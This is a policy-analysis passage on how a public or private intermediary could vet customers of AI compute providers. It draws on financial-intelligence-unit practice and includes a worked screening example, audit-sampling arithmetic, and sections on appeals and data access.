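Outside audits should begin when the intermediary starts operating. Treasury OIG's audits of access to SARs relied on records that were years old by the time the audits appeared. Congress arranged earlier audits for the separate database of company owners by requiring GAO to review how FinCEN protects that data and to publish seven annual reports. GAO found that six law-enforcement agencies had access and that the Treasury was still developing its oversight policies, so the auditors could object before thousands of people had accounts. The intermediary's auditors should also examine searches by its own staff, since the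 source of the FinCEN Files worked at FinCEN.

Regulators should have to tell the intermediary what became of every referral. FINTRAC asks for feedback but gets little, whereas German prosecutors must report how cases end. Belgium can trace how much money was recovered or penalised after its unit's referrals. Penna reports that from 1993 to 2013 Belgian courts imposed €1.152 billion in penalties and confiscations in cases the unit had forwarded, about 5 per cent of the suspicious sums involved.

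A new EU rule, *Article 27 FIU annual report* (2024), requires FIUs to publish yearly statistics on how they followed up the reports they received. Compute providers should also have to report any serious incident involving a customer whom the intermediary had cleared, because referrals alone can't reveal the cases it missed.

### An example with two checks

Suppose the intermediary vets 10,000 customers rather than only the 200 largest, and 10 of the 10,000 are a real concern. All the numbers in this example are assumed. A largely automated first check catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other customers. Analysts then review the flagged customers, keeping 90 per cent of the correct flags and 5 per cent of the false ones.

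| | Customers | Real concerns | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first check | about 209 | 9 | 4% |
| Still flagged after the review | about 18 | about 8 | 45% |
| Cleared by the review | about 191 | 0.9 | 0.5% |
| Cleared by the first check | about 9,791 | 1 | 0.01% |

The review cuts the number of innocent customers under suspicion from about 200 to 10. At the Slovenian unit's ratio of twenty reports per employee, it would take ten or eleven people a year. But it raises the expected number of dangerous customers missed from 1 to 1.9, so it spares about 211 innocent customers for every additional dangerous one it clears. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the dangerous customer might do.

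If the danger is a weapon, a more cautious review would be better. Suppose analysts kept 99 per cent of the correct flags and 20 per cent of the false ones. They would then refuse or refer about 49 customers, of whom only 18 per cent would be real concerns, but expected misses would fall to 1.1. A regulator can investigate that many customers, so the lower precision seems worth accepting.

These results also assume that analysts have information the first check lacked. If they consult the same ownership records, they will tend to repeat its mistakes. If they kept half of the false flags, for example, only 7.5 per cent of the customers still flagged would be real concerns. They need other sources, such as the intelligence reports on a customer's owners that, as *Governing Through the Cloud* describes, banks sometimes commission for high-risk cases.

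### Finding the customers it wrongly cleared

An auditor could estimate how many real concerns were missed by examining a random sample of cleared customers. If k of the n customers sampled are real concerns, the estimate is kN/n, where N is the total number cleared. In banking, a sample of 1,000 withheld reports was enough to tell a skilled filter from a weak one.

Here the intermediary has wrongly cleared about 2 of 9,982 customers. A random sample of 1,000 has only a 19 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would have to examine about 7,750 customers, more than three-quarters of the total. Estimates from a sample of 1,000 would also be crude, because an auditor who found no wrongly cleared customers would estimate that there were none in total, while an auditor who found one would estimate about ten.

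A clean result would prove little, because if an intermediary had wrongly cleared 8 of the 10 dangerous customers, there would still be a 43 per cent chance that a check of 1,000 found none of them. Samples from several years can be combined, but customers and methods of evasion change over that time.

An audit is more efficient if it concentrates on the customers most likely to have been wrongly cleared. Each of the 191 customers cleared by the review is about 46 times as likely to be a real concern as a customer cleared by the first check. Examining all 191 would be expected to find as many real concerns as examining about 4,700 cleared customers at random. A separate team with more time and new sources would have to do this, and a smaller random sample of the other cleared customers would still be worthwhile.

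Auditors could also pose as customers with false owners or invented projects. If they posed as 50 such customers and the intermediary caught 45, its true catch rate for cases of that kind would probably lie between 78 and 97 per cent. This test works even though real cases are scarce. But auditors can only test tricks they have thought of, and a fake company may be easier to spot than a real one with a hidden purpose.

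### Can anyone act on a bare conclusion?

Early Canadian experience suggests that police would struggle to use disclosures that contain only bare details. At first, FINTRAC could send them nothing more than the basic facts of transactions. Its officers delivered disclosures by hand but could not discuss why it was suspicious. Police told the auditors that SARs they received directly from banks were often more useful, because they were more recent and gave reasons. Police usually just stored a disclosure unless it concerned an existing case. They could ask a judge for the rest of the file, but by 2004 they had done so only twice.

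Parliament responded to the audit with *Bill C-25* (Parliament of Canada, 2006), which became law two years after it. A senior auditor told MPs that the bill seemed to let FINTRAC disclose more of the context behind its decisions (openparliament.ca, 2006). Detectives need both facts and an explanation, but Canadian police had received only the facts, and a strict intermediary would send only the explanation.

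Most of the intermediary's conclusions don't need to be investigated. A refusal takes effect when the provider declines the order, and a cleared customer needs no further action. Only referrals need an investigation, and for those the regulator should be able to ask a judge for the file. The standard should be reasonable grounds to suspect, which a well-founded referral would normally meet. Canada required reasonable grounds to believe that someone had committed an offence, and police said that disclosures generally fell short of that standard. This exception means that the intermediary sometimes hands over more than its conclusions, but in the example it could affect at most about 18 customers in 10,000.

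### Will regulators demand the data after the first failure?

They probably will. In the example, about two dangerous customers get through, and a minister would be asked why officials had no access to those customers' files. Some proposals give regulators the records from the start. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators inspect providers' customer records and usage logs directly.

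The law could require an inquiry after any failure. An outside inspector would see the complete file on the customer concerned, including the reasons staff gave for clearing it, and would publish the findings. Other customers' files would stay closed. The inquiry would answer the legitimate question of what went wrong. It might find that the threshold was wrong or that there were too few staff, and opening the database would not fix either problem.

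It would also help if the intermediary held less data. *Sharing The Secret* (2026) discusses cryptographic methods that let a monitor check a stream of records, such as bank clients' transactions, against a rule without seeing the records. The party that supplies the records does not learn the rule, so it cannot tell customers how to stay below a secret limit.

Such methods might suit adding up a customer's computing across several providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that audits of customers' total computing would probably require providers to share information, because evaders could split their work among several providers. But no formula can establish whether the Singaporean company is really training a weather model. The intermediary would still need documents to judge that, and a determined legislature could still give others access to them.

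### Should the intermediary be public or private?

FIUs are state bodies, and someone is accountable for what they do. In 2005 an official from FINTRAC, Canada's FIU, told a House of Commons committee that the finance minister was accountable to Parliament for the unit's activities. No minister would be accountable for a private intermediary. If providers chose and paid the intermediary, it would also have a reason to clear their customers. And it would lack an FIU's access to tax and police records, which is much of the reason an FIU analyst's check is better than a bank's.

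Supporters of a private body can answer that foreign customers may trust it more than an American agency, and that a minister could not simply order it to investigate critics, as people feared had happened in Serbia. But in the United States, private ownership alone gives customers' records little legal protection from the government. Under *United States v. Miller*, customers generally have no constitutional protection for records they give to a business, so the government might obtain the intermediary's files with a subpoena unless Congress prohibited this.

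A public body with its own budget and legal independence therefore looks like the better choice. Belgium's FIU is a useful model. It is a public authority funded by the businesses that report to it, and a board of eight financial experts, three of them seconded prosecutors, decides which cases to forward. A private company could still run the automated first check under contract, but the public body would make every decision to refuse or refer.

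### How could a customer appeal?

In the example, about 10 of the 18 customers who remain flagged have done nothing wrong. A refusal could set an honest company back by months, so the company needs a quick way to challenge it. The reason code helps because a company that receives "owner not verified" can send better documents, whereas the florist never learns that a SAR exists.

The intermediary should hear from the customer before a refusal becomes final. If it still refuses, a reviewer who took no part in the decision should see the whole file and be able to overturn the refusal, with a further appeal to a court. If telling a customer about a referral would spoil an investigation, the reviewer could check the file without the customer's knowledge, as data-protection regulators can in the EU.

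Evaders would use appeals to learn which false documents work. The intermediary can limit this by giving refused customers the reason code but not the underlying evidence, and by linking repeated applications from the same people. Appeals would also put pressure on staff to clear more customers, because only refused customers complain. Staff might gradually clear too many, so the auditors' planted customers are needed to counter that pressure.
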